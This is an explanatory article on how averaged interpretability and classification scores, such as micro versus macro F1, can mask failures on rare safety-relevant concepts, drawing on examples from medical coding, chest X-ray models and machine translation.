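# How average scores can hide interpretability failures on rare safety-relevant concepts

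## What does an interpretability score average over?

Interpretability research studies which properties of a text an AI model's internal numbers represent, and whether changing those numbers changes what the model writes. Researchers usually give an interpretability method a single score, averaged over many words, prompts or concepts. That average can stay high while the method fails on a few rare concepts, some of which matter most for safety.

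In an invented example, a language model sorts messages to a health service and makes 100 errors. Ninety-three involve messages about appointments, refills and bills, and seven involve messages that mention self-harm. A researcher finds a change to the model's internals that repairs all 93 everyday errors and none of the seven. The 93% repair rate would look very good in a table of results, even though the change doesn't help the people who mentioned self-harm. The figure is correct, but it is an average over all errors, and few of those errors involved self-harm.

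### Concepts and the methods that look for them

A concept is a property that a text or case may have, such as "mentions self-harm" or "is about baseball". A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a concept, which is a characteristic that people put into words, from a feature, which is one of the numbers a network computes. People have to match concepts to features, and they can match them incorrectly.

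A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one concept. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations h at some layer, and fit weights w so that the sum w·h is high for the first group and low for the second. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends them as a low-compute monitor for misuse but warns that probes trained on short texts fail on long ones.

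A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no list of concepts in advance. It takes in activations, computes a much longer list of units, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activations as a sum of the few active ones. In one common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x is the original, x̂ the rebuilt copy and z the list of units; the second term, weighted by λ, penalises activity in the units. Each unit is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept. To name a latent, researchers (or another language model) look at the texts on which it is strongly active. Peng and colleagues list some of the resulting names, including the Byzantine Empire and the dangers of bleach and ammonia.

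An intervention is a change to a model's activations meant to change its output. Steering is an intervention that strengthens or weakens a concept. The simpler form adds a direction v to the activations h with strength α, giving h + αv. The other form, called clamping, sets an SAE latent to a chosen value. To clamp a latent, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first run the SAE and save the difference between the activations and its reconstruction of them. They then overwrite the latent, rebuild the activations, and add the saved difference back.

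In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose a list of concepts beforehand and make the model compute its answer through them, so that a user can look up a concept's value and override it. One such model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has 33,732 medical concepts. The fixed list is also a weakness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that safety work often concerns failures nobody has thought of yet, and that a method that discovers concepts may be more useful for those failures than one that needs the concepts specified in advance.

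### Detecting a concept and acting on it

Researchers in this literature often conflate the claim that a method detects a concept with the claim that acting on what the method found changes the model's behaviour as intended. Barez and colleagues accept a successful probe as support for saying that a property "is encoded" in the activations, but not for concluding that "the model uses" it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers can train a good probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

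The gap is large in practice. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores the same methods on detection and steering for 500 concepts. On detection, linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.940, where AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one. On steering, the same probes averaged 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detect the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

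A direction that detects a concept well can still steer a model poorly, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a geometric explanation. Texts that share a concept still differ in many other ways. A good probe tilts away from the directions in which they vary most, because that variation makes texts with the concept harder to distinguish from texts without it. Steering doesn't require this tilt and works better close to the mean difference, the straight line from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found this separation between probing and steering directions in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

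Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested 50 concepts in four families of models and found that the effect of a direction also depends on the text the model is processing. Steering along the same direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. When they confined probes to directions that the rest of the model is sensitive to, median steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection fell by only 3%. So part of the gap between detection and steering comes from how researchers choose directions, and choosing better ones narrows it. Until the gap closes, a high detection score is weak evidence that steering will work, whether the concept is rare or common.

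### Counting hits and misses

Most scores in this field are calculated from four counts. The counts below come from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct spotted the 144 of 400 patient cases that doctors had judged hazardous.

| | Model flags a hazard | Model flags none |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 65 true positives | 79 false negatives |
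| No hazard | 40 false positives | 216 true negatives |

Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds: 65 of 144, or 45%. Medicine calls it sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true: 65 of 105, or 62%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 130/249 or 0.52. True negatives appear nowhere in that formula. (Basu and colleagues sorted the model's replies by keyword, and a more careful reading raises recall to 73%, so the table is better as an illustration than as a verdict on the model.)

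The correction rate is the share of a model's errors that an intervention corrects, and the disruption rate is the share of its correct answers that the intervention makes wrong. The most successful steering in this experiment turned 19 of the 79 misses into hits, a correction rate of 24%, and lost 4 of the 65 hits, a disruption rate of 6%. Recall therefore rose from 65 to 80 of the 144 cases.

Correction and disruption rates depend on which errors and which correct answers they cover. Basu and colleagues compute both rates on the hazard cases alone, leaving out the 256 harmless cases. An intervention that made the model label every message an emergency would therefore score 100% correction and 0% disruption, even though it would turn all 216 true negatives into false positives.

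### From tokens to a headline number

A published score has usually gone through several rounds of averaging, and each round shifts weight towards some cases and away from others.

The first round of averaging happens within a single text. Many methods produce a score for every token, while the label ("this message mentions self-harm") applies to the whole message. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to combine the token scores into one, taking the maximum or taking the mean. Suppose a message has 200 tokens and four of them mention self-harm. The maximum uses only the highest token score, while the mean gives all 200 tokens equal weight, so a short mention in a long message can have little effect on the result. Jørgensen and Hansen use a different rule to match latents to labels. They count a latent as present if it is active on more than a set share of the tokens, and the lowest share they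 try is 5%. A latent active on only those four tokens, or 2%, would count as absent.

A score also averages over prompts. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention on a behaviour as its expected value over a set of prompts, so the most common kinds of prompt in the set count most. If nine in ten prompts about self-harm state it outright, the oblique ones have little effect on the average. The result also depends on whether the set includes prompts where the concept is missing. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports averages over all sentences and over only those that activate the feature. The two can be very different. If a latent is active in one sentence in a hundred, and switching it off changes the model's answer in half of those, the effect is 50% where the latent is active and 0.5% over the whole set, since switching off an inactive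 latent does nothing.

An average score also depends on how the concepts are combined. The 93% in the opening example pools all errors, so the concepts with the most errors dominate. Another method is to score each concept separately and take the unweighted mean. *Steerable by Design* (2026) does this in its main test. At a given steering strength, it averages the scores of ten replies for each of 100 concepts, then averages the 100 results. If self-harm were one of those concepts, it would count as much as "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures", which is one of them.

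Some evaluations leave out concepts before averaging. Jørgensen and Hansen drop every label that occurs fewer than 50 times in their data. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it gives the rarest labels a weight of zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) averages over latents. It matches each latent to the true feature it fits best, scores the match, and reports the mean. A feature that is no latent's best match is left out of that mean rather than counted as a low score.

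Scores averaged over concepts can be averaged again over datasets, layers and models. Wu and colleagues average over four settings, two layers in each of two models. Their steering method, ReFT-r1, scores 0.543 overall, the mean of results ranging from 0.401 to 0.633. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation with 113 detection tasks, including one that tests whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A plain mean over these datasets gives the basketball task the same weight as any safety-relevant task among them.

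The last level is the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds and average the results to show that they are stable. For SAEs, this average can make the results look more stable than they are. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent and semantically clear latents tend to recur across runs, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially, and often fewer than half of all latents stay the same. The overall mean could therefore stay nearly constant between seeds even if each run missed different concepts.

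### Three ways to be rare

A concept can be rare in the training data, in the test set or in use, and the consequences differ.

Rarity in training data limits what a method can learn. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a clear example from bird photographs. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and the SAE formed no latent for that concept. None of the four images retrieved for it showed a bird with the right colour.

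Researchers partly determine how rare a concept is in a test set. Wu and colleagues took concepts that were present in half of their test texts and reduced that share to about 1% by adding 3,600 texts without them. Rarity in the test set affects how far anyone can trust a score. Only two of the 200 cases in the doctors' half of the data from Basu and colleagues concern suicide risk, so a method can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on them.

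A concept is rare in use if it seldom comes up once people rely on the system. Rarity in use can differ greatly from rarity in the test set. Hazards make up 66% of the cases that the doctors wrote but 6% of the real patient messages in the same study. A concept that is rare in use can still come up many times if the system handles enough queries. Barez and colleagues describe work that uses a small sample of queries to forecast rare harmful behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to a thousand times as many queries.

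Safety-relevant concepts are often rare. Most messages to a health service, for example, are routine, and few are emergencies. Developers also deliberately make some dangerous material rare. In the Deep Ignorance project, which Barez and colleagues summarise, researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of their models' training data.

Rarity and safety relevance overlap only loosely. Purple underparts on a bird are rare but harmless, while problems with taking prescribed medicine are the largest hazard category among the doctors' cases, with 16 of the 132 hazards. Giving extra weight to every rare concept would therefore increase the weight of purple underparts as well as of suicidal patients. To separate them, someone has to judge how much harm a missed case would do, which can't be determined from a concept's frequency.

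## How can two averages of the same results disagree?

An average over concepts gives each concept a weight, so two averages with different weights can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. In an invented example, a language model that sorts health messages makes 1,000 errors involving four concepts. Researchers try two interventions, X and Y, and count the errors each one repairs.

| Concept | Errors | X repairs | Y repairs |
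|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 900 | 855 (95%) | 765 (85%) |
| Refills | 80 | 72 (90%) | 68 (85%) |
| Drug interactions | 15 | 3 (20%) | 12 (80%) |
| Self-harm | 5 | 0 (0%) | 4 (80%) |
| All errors pooled (micro average) | 1,000 | 930 (93.0%) | 849 (84.9%) |
| Mean of the four rates (macro average) | | 51.25% | 82.5% |

X wins on the micro average by about 8 points, and Y wins on the macro average by about 31. Both calculations are correct.

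In the micro average, a concept's weight is its share of the errors, which is 90% for appointments and 0.5% for self-harm. X can therefore fail on every self-harm error and lose only half a point. In the macro average each concept has a weight of 25%, so one repaired self-harm error adds five points, as much as 180 repaired appointment errors. (That also makes the macro average sensitive to luck when a concept has so few cases.)

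The gap between the two averages has a simple formula. Write r_c for the repair rate on concept c, n_c for its number of errors, N for all errors and K for the number of concepts. Then

micro − macro = Σ (n_c/N − 1/K) · r_c

The bracket is positive for concepts with more than an equal share of the errors and negative for the rest, so the gap is large when a method does much better on common concepts than on rare ones. The gap is 41.75 points for X and 2.4 points for Y. A small gap can still hide a failure on one concept. A method that repaired 50%, 50%, 100% and 0% of the errors for the four concepts would score 50.5% on the micro average and 50% on the macro average while repairing no self-harm errors.

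The micro average also depends on how researchers built the test set. If they had collected 250 errors for each concept and the repair rates had stayed the same, X's micro average would have been 51.25%, equal to its macro average. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, likewise describes macro recall as the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were the same size.

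Opitz also gives a real example of averages that disagree, from a 2017 competition in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked the systems by macro recall, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had a macro recall of 66.9%, but its accuracy was 66.4%, higher than the winners' 65.1% and 65.8%. Its recall was also more even across the three classes, ranging from 64.0% to 69.8%, while one winner's ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%. A macro average can thus favour a system with uneven recall if its strong classes make up for its weak ones.

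### Formulas for the four averages

Let TP_c, FP_c and FN_c be the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives for concept c. The concept has n_c = TP_c + FN_c true cases, and its recall is R_c = TP_c / n_c. Its correction rate is the share of its errors that are repaired. For the per-example average, let t_i be the number of concepts present in text i, h_i the number of those that the method finds, and M the number of texts.

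| Average | Formula for recall | What has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Σ TP_c / Σ (TP_c + FN_c) | Each true case of any concept |
| Macro | (1/K) Σ R_c | Each concept |
| Frequency-weighted | Σ (n_c/N) · R_c | Each true case of any concept |
| Per-example | (1/M) Σ h_i / t_i | Each text |

Precision is calculated the same way, but with flagged cases (TP_c + FP_c) in the denominator. Micro F1 is 2ΣTP_c / (2ΣTP_c + ΣFP_c + ΣFN_c). *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures* (Metz, Spolaôr and colleagues, 2015) gives per-example F1 as the mean of 2h_i / (t_i + p_i), where p_i is the number of concepts the method flags in text i.

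*aggmetrics* (Prati, 2026) treats the micro, macro and per-example averages as one operation on a grid with a row for each text and a column for each concept. The micro average adds up the whole grid before calculating a score. The macro average calculates a score for each column and takes the mean, and the per-example average does the same for each row.

Per-example averages can be even higher than micro averages when a method misses a rare concept. Suppose ten messages all mention appointments and one of them also mentions self-harm, and a method finds every appointment but misses the self-harm. Nine messages have a recall of 100% and one has 50%, so the per-example average is 95%. Micro recall is 10 out of 11, or 91%, and macro recall is 50%. The miss lowers the per-example average least because the method still gets half credit on that message for finding the appointment.

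The table gives the micro and frequency-weighted averages the same description because for recall they are the same number. Each n_c cancels:

Σ (n_c/N) · (TP_c/n_c) = Σ TP_c / N

It is easy to overlook that weighting recall by concept frequency undoes the equal treatment of concepts that the macro average is meant to provide. The documentation for *recall_score* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, describes this weighting as a way to "account for label imbalance", and yardstick, a package for the statistics language R, suggests it for data with large imbalances. But weighted recall equals micro recall, so a paper that reports both has reported one result twice.

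The cancellation works because the weights match the denominators of the scores. Prati states the general rule that, for measures that are a ratio of weighted counts, the micro average equals a macro average weighted by each concept's denominator. The denominator of F1 includes flagged cases as well as true ones, so weighting F1 by class size gives a different number from micro F1. In an example from scikit-learn's *f1_score* documentation, three classes of two cases each have F1 scores of 0.8, 0 and 0. The weighted F1 is 0.27 and the micro F1 is 0.33. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and notes that an additional error can sometimes raise weighted F1.

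Micro F1 equals accuracy when each case has exactly one true label, the classifier gives exactly one answer, and the calculation includes every class. Every wrong answer is then a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the class the classifier chose. With C correct answers and E wrong ones, the pooled counts are C true positives, E false positives and E false negatives. Micro F1 is therefore 2C / (2C + 2E) = C / (C + E), which is the accuracy. Micro precision and micro recall have the same value.

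The result changes if the calculation leaves out a class. In the 400 patient cases from Basu and colleagues described earlier, the model's F1 for hazards was 0.52. If "no hazard" is also treated as a class, the 216 harmless cases that the model labelled correctly count as true positives, and micro F1 for the same answers rises to 281 out of 400, or 0.70.

Micro and macro averages can also agree and both be misleading. Metz and colleagues point out that the two are identical for per-label accuracy, because every label has the same denominator, the total number of texts. A detector that never flags a concept present in 5 of 1,000 messages is 99.5% accurate on that concept, so the failure barely lowers even a macro average. Prati gives the extreme case of a classifier that chooses among ten classes and is always wrong. Each answer is wrong about two classes, the true one and the chosen one,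 and right about the other eight, so the per-label accuracy is 80%.

### Two formulas for macro F1

Researchers who agree to report macro F1 may still calculate different things. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name:

- Averaged F1 is the mean of the classes' separate F1 scores, (1/K) Σ 2P_cR_c / (P_c + R_c), where P_c is the precision for class c.
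- F1 of averages takes the mean precision P̄ and the mean recall R̄ over all classes, and then calculates 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases of class A and 100 of class B. A classifier correctly labels 100 of the A cases and labels everything else B. For class A, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1. For class B, its precision is 0.1, because only 100 of its 1,000 B labels are right, and its recall is 1. F1 is 0.18 for each class, so the averaged F1 is 0.18. But mean precision and mean recall are both 0.55, so the F1 of averages is 0.55. The classifier labels 200 of the 1,100 cases correctly, or 18%.

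The F1 of averages is so high because it combines A's precision with B's recall. A high averaged F1 requires good precision and good recall on the same class. Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class, and that the difference can approach 0.5.

They also show that the F1 of averages depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 cases right and 10,000 wrong. The F1 of averages is 0.505 if all the errors mistake one class for the other, but 0.020 if half of them go each way. Averaged F1 is 0.020 both times. The choice of average can also change a ranking. In another example, a shift towards one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

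Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 for two reasons. People usually choose macro F1 to give frequent and infrequent classes equal weight, and the F1 of averages can give misleadingly high scores to classifiers that are heavily biased towards one kind of error, especially on imbalanced data. A detector that produces many false alarms for a rare concept is one example. They write that researchers should at least state which formula they used.

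Opitz later examined 42 papers describing language processing competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One team reported that it had developed its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 from average precision and average recall. That formula also appears in the overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) and the medical coding paper *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024). A reader who compares macro F1 scores from two papers should first check that both used the same formula.

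### Concepts with no cases or no predictions

Some concepts have no score to average. Recall divides by the number of true cases, so it is undefined for a concept with no cases in the test set. Precision divides by the number of flagged cases, so it is undefined for a concept that the method never flags. F1 calculated from the counts is undefined only when a concept has neither true cases nor flags. Rare concepts are the most likely to have undefined scores, particularly in small test sets.

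A macro average needs a rule for concepts whose score is undefined. Prati's package lets the researcher leave the concept out, score it 0, score it 1, or return "not a number". Other packages apply a default that the researcher may never notice. For undefined recall, scikit-learn uses 0 and prints a warning. One example in its documentation has three classes, but all six test cases belong to the first, and the classifier gets three of them right. Recall is 0.5 for that class and undefined for the other two. The macro recall is 0.17 if the undefined values count as 0, 0.83 if they count as 1, and 0.50 if they are left out. By default, yardstick leaves them out, also with a warning, so the same answers would score 0.17 in scikit-learn and 0.50 in yardstick.

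Leaving a concept out of the average is reasonable when the test set has no cases of it. It is riskier for precision, because yardstick also drops a concept that has true cases if the classifier never predicted it. Suppose a method has a precision of 0.90 on each of three everyday concepts and never flags self-harm, although several messages mention it. Its macro precision is 0.90, because self-harm is left out. If the method flagged one message for self-harm and was wrong, its precision on self-harm would be 0 and its macro precision would fall to 0.675. The method therefore scores higher by never flagging self-harm than by flagging it once incorrectly. Macro recall and macro F1 don't have this flaw, since both count a missed concept as 0.

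Scoring undefined values as 0 causes the opposite problem. When texts can have several labels, scikit-learn by default gives an F1 of 0 to a concept that is absent from the test set and that the method correctly never flags. When each text has one label, scikit-learn averages over every class that appears in either the true labels or the predictions, so one mistaken prediction of a class absent from the true labels adds a score of 0 to the average. If the other three classes each had an F1 of about 0.90, this one mistake would lower macro F1 to about 0.68. Differences of this size between two published scores may have nothing to do with the methods.

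### A change that micro F1 missed

In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) reports that macro F1 more than tripled while micro F1 hardly changed. Kumar used a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words, to label about 1,000 Reuters news stories with topics from a list of 20. The stories had an average of 1.2 topics each.

The original prompt listed all the topics at once and left a masked yes-or-no answer for each. The model answered yes to the first topic, "earn" (company earnings), for every story in the test set. When Kumar reordered the topics, the same problem affected whichever came first. Kumar then asked about each topic in a separate prompt, which removed the effect of position. Macro F1 rose from 10.9 to 38.2, while micro F1 fell from 41.6 to 40.6.

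Micro F1 looked acceptable because "earn" is a very common topic, so always answering yes is often right. The macro average gives "earn" only one twentieth of the weight, so a score of 100 on that topic and 0 on the other nineteen would give a macro F1 of 5.

A different improvement, from rewording the question, did not show up in macro F1. After switching to a version of the model trained to follow instructions, Kumar tried several wordings and picked the best on 200 labelled examples. Micro F1 rose from 60.6 to 78.1, while macro F1 went from 67.2 to 66.0, well within the variation between runs.

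The Reuters results also include a real case like that of methods X and Y. BERT, an older language model that Kumar trained on labelled stories, scored 83.5 on micro F1 and 34.0 on macro F1. The instruction-trained diffusion model scored 60.6 and 67.2 with its original question, which puts BERT 23 points ahead on micro F1 but 33 behind on macro F1. Training on labelled stories doesn't have to produce such a large gap between the two averages, since RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored 89.4 and 77.6. RoBERTa scored only 6 points higher than BERT on micro F1 but 44 points higher on macro F1.

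Kumar chose each method's cut-off between yes and no using micro F1 on the 200 labelled examples. This may have widened these gaps, because a cut-off that suits common topics may suit rare ones badly. The choice of average can therefore affect how a method behaves as well as how it is scored.

The size of a gap between common and rare cases also depends on how the results are averaged. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked eight small language models to diagnose rare diseases from patients' clinical findings. The models' first answer was right for about 40% of patients with the less rare diseases and at most 5% of those with the rarest, at least an eightfold drop. When the researchers averaged over diseases instead of patients, the drop was two- to sixfold.

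### Why translation researchers count rare words

One of the clearer arguments for macro averages comes from machine translation. *Macro-Average* (Gowda, Lignos and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a few common words make up most of any text. BLEU, the most widely used automatic score for translations, gives every word in the output equal weight. A system therefore gains more from getting "if", "and" and "but" right than from getting "xylophone" right, even though losing "xylophone" costs the reader more of the meaning.

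Gowda and colleagues treat each distinct word as a class. They calculate its F1 from how often it appears in the system's translation, how often it appears in a human reference translation, and how many of those appearances match. Their MacroF1 is the unweighted mean of these scores over all words in either text, with a score of 0 for a word that appears in only one of them. Their MicroF1 weights each word's F1 by its count in the reference plus one, rather than calculating one score from pooled counts.

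They first compared these scores with human judgements of nine systems that turn database entries into English. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. On whether the text had the right meaning, MacroF1 reached 0.72, MicroF1 0.61 and BLEU 0.50. On fluency, the order was reversed, with BLEU at 0.44, MicroF1 at 0.33 and MacroF1 at 0.22, though none of these was statistically significant. This is the pattern the argument predicts, but nine systems make only 36 pairs, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.61 means that MacroF1 agreed with the human ranking on just two more pairs than MicroF1 did.

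Two French-to-English translation systems, one trained with human translations and one without, had almost the same BLEU score (31.1 and 31.2, respectively), but their MacroF1 scores were 41.6 and 33.6. The systems trained on human translations had higher MacroF1 scores in all six translation directions tested. They also scored higher on BLEURT, a metric trained on human judgements. In one experiment, MacroF1 was the best predictor of how well people could search translated documents in five of six settings, though BLEURT did better in another experiment.

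The choice between the two averages made little difference to how well scores matched overall human judgements of translation quality. In data from the 2019 translation competition, mean agreement was 0.821 for MacroF1 and 0.818 for MicroF1, and in the 2017 data MicroF1 was ahead, 0.742 to 0.714. So macro averaging helped most in assessing whether a translation preserved the meaning.

The argument only partly applies to safety-relevant concepts. Rare words tend to carry more meaning than common ones, so it makes sense to give them more weight across translation as a whole. Rare concepts don't reliably matter more than common ones, since some are harmless. A macro average over concepts may therefore still need harm weights, based on how bad it is to miss a case of each concept.

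## What has medicine learned from scoring rare diagnoses?

Researchers who build diagnostic software face the same choice of averages, because a few diagnoses are very common and most are rare. Medical coding is a well-studied example. Hospitals need a list of codes for each patient's diagnoses and procedures, for billing and statistics, and a trained coder compiles it from the doctors' notes. This takes a professional about half an hour per hospital case, and *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is slow. The American version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has more than 70,000 codes, and the coder has to choose the most specific one that applies. Sepsis comes up 39 times in several chapters, with separate codes for sepsis from anthrax and sepsis after a procedure.

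Automated coding software reads the same notes and assigns the codes itself. Each code is in effect a concept that a record either has or lacks. Many researchers train and test this software on MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, where most codes are rare in both the training and test sets. In *Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning*, Lu, Reddy and colleagues (2023) count about 50,000 usable notes in the MIMIC-III version and report that 51.6% of its codes occur fewer than six times. A macro average over all the codes therefore gives more than half its weight to codes with at most five examples.

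### Micro and macro F1 in medical coding

The averages are far apart for two recent systems. *ACE-ICD* (2025) trains a coding model on notes with their acronyms expanded. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) uses a method called SemICD, in which a small language model, Gemma3-4B, generates the codes.

| System | Test | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-ICD | MIMIC-III, 50 most frequent codes | 75.0 | 71.6 |
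| ACE-ICD | MIMIC-III, all codes | 62.7 | 13.2 |
| SemICD | MIMIC-III, all codes | 56.6 | 11.7 |
| SemICD | MIMIC-IV, all codes | 58.9 | 12.0 |

The gap is about 3 points on the 50 most frequent codes and about 50 points on the full list. Motzfeldt and colleagues point out that many earlier studies reported only the 50-code test, so readers of those studies could not have seen the larger gap.

On the full list of codes, ACE-ICD's micro F1 was 2.0 points above the previous best result, but its macro F1 was 0.8 points below. Anyone who looked only at micro F1 would have seen only the improvement. Using a separate cut-off for each code raised macro F1 to 14.3, slightly above the previous best, so part of the shortfall came from where the cut-off had been set.

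The two averages can also rank medical coding systems in opposite orders. Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system in which a language model looks up codes in the classification's alphabetical index, as human coders do. They compared it with PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on labelled records, with both choosing from about 1,000 codes. PLM-ICD scored higher on micro F1 (0.48 to 0.43), while the new system's largest version scored higher on macro F1 (0.28 to 0.25). They attribute this to PLM-ICD having trained on records from the same intensive care unit as the test records and learned which codes are common there. The macro result is less reliable than the micro result because the test records come from a collection with about 4,000 annotations, or roughly four per code, so one or two records can change a code's score a great deal.

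In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2023) retrained the leading models under identical conditions and looked more closely at the effect of code frequency. All the models performed poorly on rare codes, while document length made little difference. According to Motzfeldt and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, it found that a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its frequency up to about 100 training examples and then levels off. If the rise is roughly linear on that scale, going from 1 example to 10 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100.

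The usual training method is one reason for this pattern. The model learns from small random batches of records, each with roughly the same mix of codes as the whole dataset. Frequent codes therefore affect nearly every training step and rare codes affect very few, so the model learns to predict rare codes less often than it should.

### An error in earlier macro scores

Edin and colleagues also found that earlier papers had calculated macro F1 in a "sub-optimal" way, and that correcting the calculation doubled the score. Codes with no true cases most likely explain the difference. *Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention* (2018) found no true cases for 54% of the codes in its full-length tests. Recall is undefined for such codes, and the paper reported macro F1 only for the 50 most frequent codes. If researchers score every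 absent code as 0, a perfect system gets a macro F1 of 46%. Leaving those codes out multiplies any system's score by 1/0.46, or about 2.2, which is close to the doubling that Edin and colleagues found.

The confusion described earlier between two formulas for macro F1 is a less likely cause. Coding papers use both formulas. *Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) reports averaged F1, and the GPT-3.5 paper reports the F1 of averages. But the F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, so replacing it with averaged F1 could not have doubled a score.

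Papers also differ in which codes they average over. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022) uses the codes in its test set, and notes that earlier work often used the codes in the training set or the 50 most frequent codes. Two macro F1 scores on MIMIC are comparable only if they cover the same codes.

Even so, the correction wouldn't close the gap between macro and micro F1. If ACE-ICD's macro F1 of 13.2 counts absent codes as 0 and 54% of the codes are absent, its macro F1 over the remaining codes would be about 29, still less than half of its micro F1.

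### Serious cases hidden inside a class

The rare diagnoses discussed so far each had their own code, so a macro average could give them some weight. But a dangerous kind of case often has no label of its own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subtypes within a labelled class. For example, a "lung cancer" label covers solid and partly solid tumours in different parts of the lung.

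Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They took an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the pneumothorax cases it missed showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not.

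The model's AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, in line with published results. For cases with a drain, its AUROC was 0.94 and its precision was 0.90, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, which means that doctors had already found and treated them. The overall score hid the model's much weaker performance on untreated cases, which are the ones that can be fatal.

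The same team found smaller differences in a model for hip fractures, which had an AUROC of 0.994. The model's recall was 98.1% on all 643 fractures, but 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures (through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% on the 38 that were hard to see. That works out to about 12 missed fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13% of the total.

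A model can also perform poorly on a common condition. In a third dataset, of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal class but had an AUROC of only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had caught just 60% of cases. Images with metal hardware such as screws made up 11% of the abnormal class and had the highest AUROC, 0.98, because metal is easy to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the poor performance on degenerative disease unlikely to matter to patients, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

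### Why no average over the labels can show this

Two systems could each find 80 of the 100 pneumothorax cases in a test set where 80 cases have a chest drain and 20 do not.

| | With drain (80) | Without drain (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A finds | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| System B finds | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

A misses 16 of the 20 untreated patients and B misses four. But the only label is "pneumothorax", so both systems have 80 true positives and 20 false negatives. If they also raise the same number of false alarms and perform alike on the other classes, every score calculated from the class counts is identical. That includes the micro and macro averages and even the lowest score of any class. In general, if a share q of the class belongs to the hidden subtype, the class's recall is

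R = (1 − q) · r_visible + q · r_hidden

where r_visible and r_hidden are the recalls on the two parts. Averages over classes take in R, and many different pairs of r_visible and r_hidden give the same R. A harm weight on pneumothorax doesn't help either, because it applies equally to treated and untreated patients.

Someone has to add information about the subtypes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

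- Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test set. This gives exact scores, but only for subtypes that the experts thought of.
- A specialist can look through the model's errors for patterns, which is how the chest drains came to light. A very rare subtype may produce too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.
- An algorithm can sort the cases of one class into clusters by their activations, and researchers can compare the error rates of the clusters.

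They tested the third approach with k-means, a simple clustering method. It worked well on the pneumothorax cases, with drains in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It failed on the bone and joint images, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

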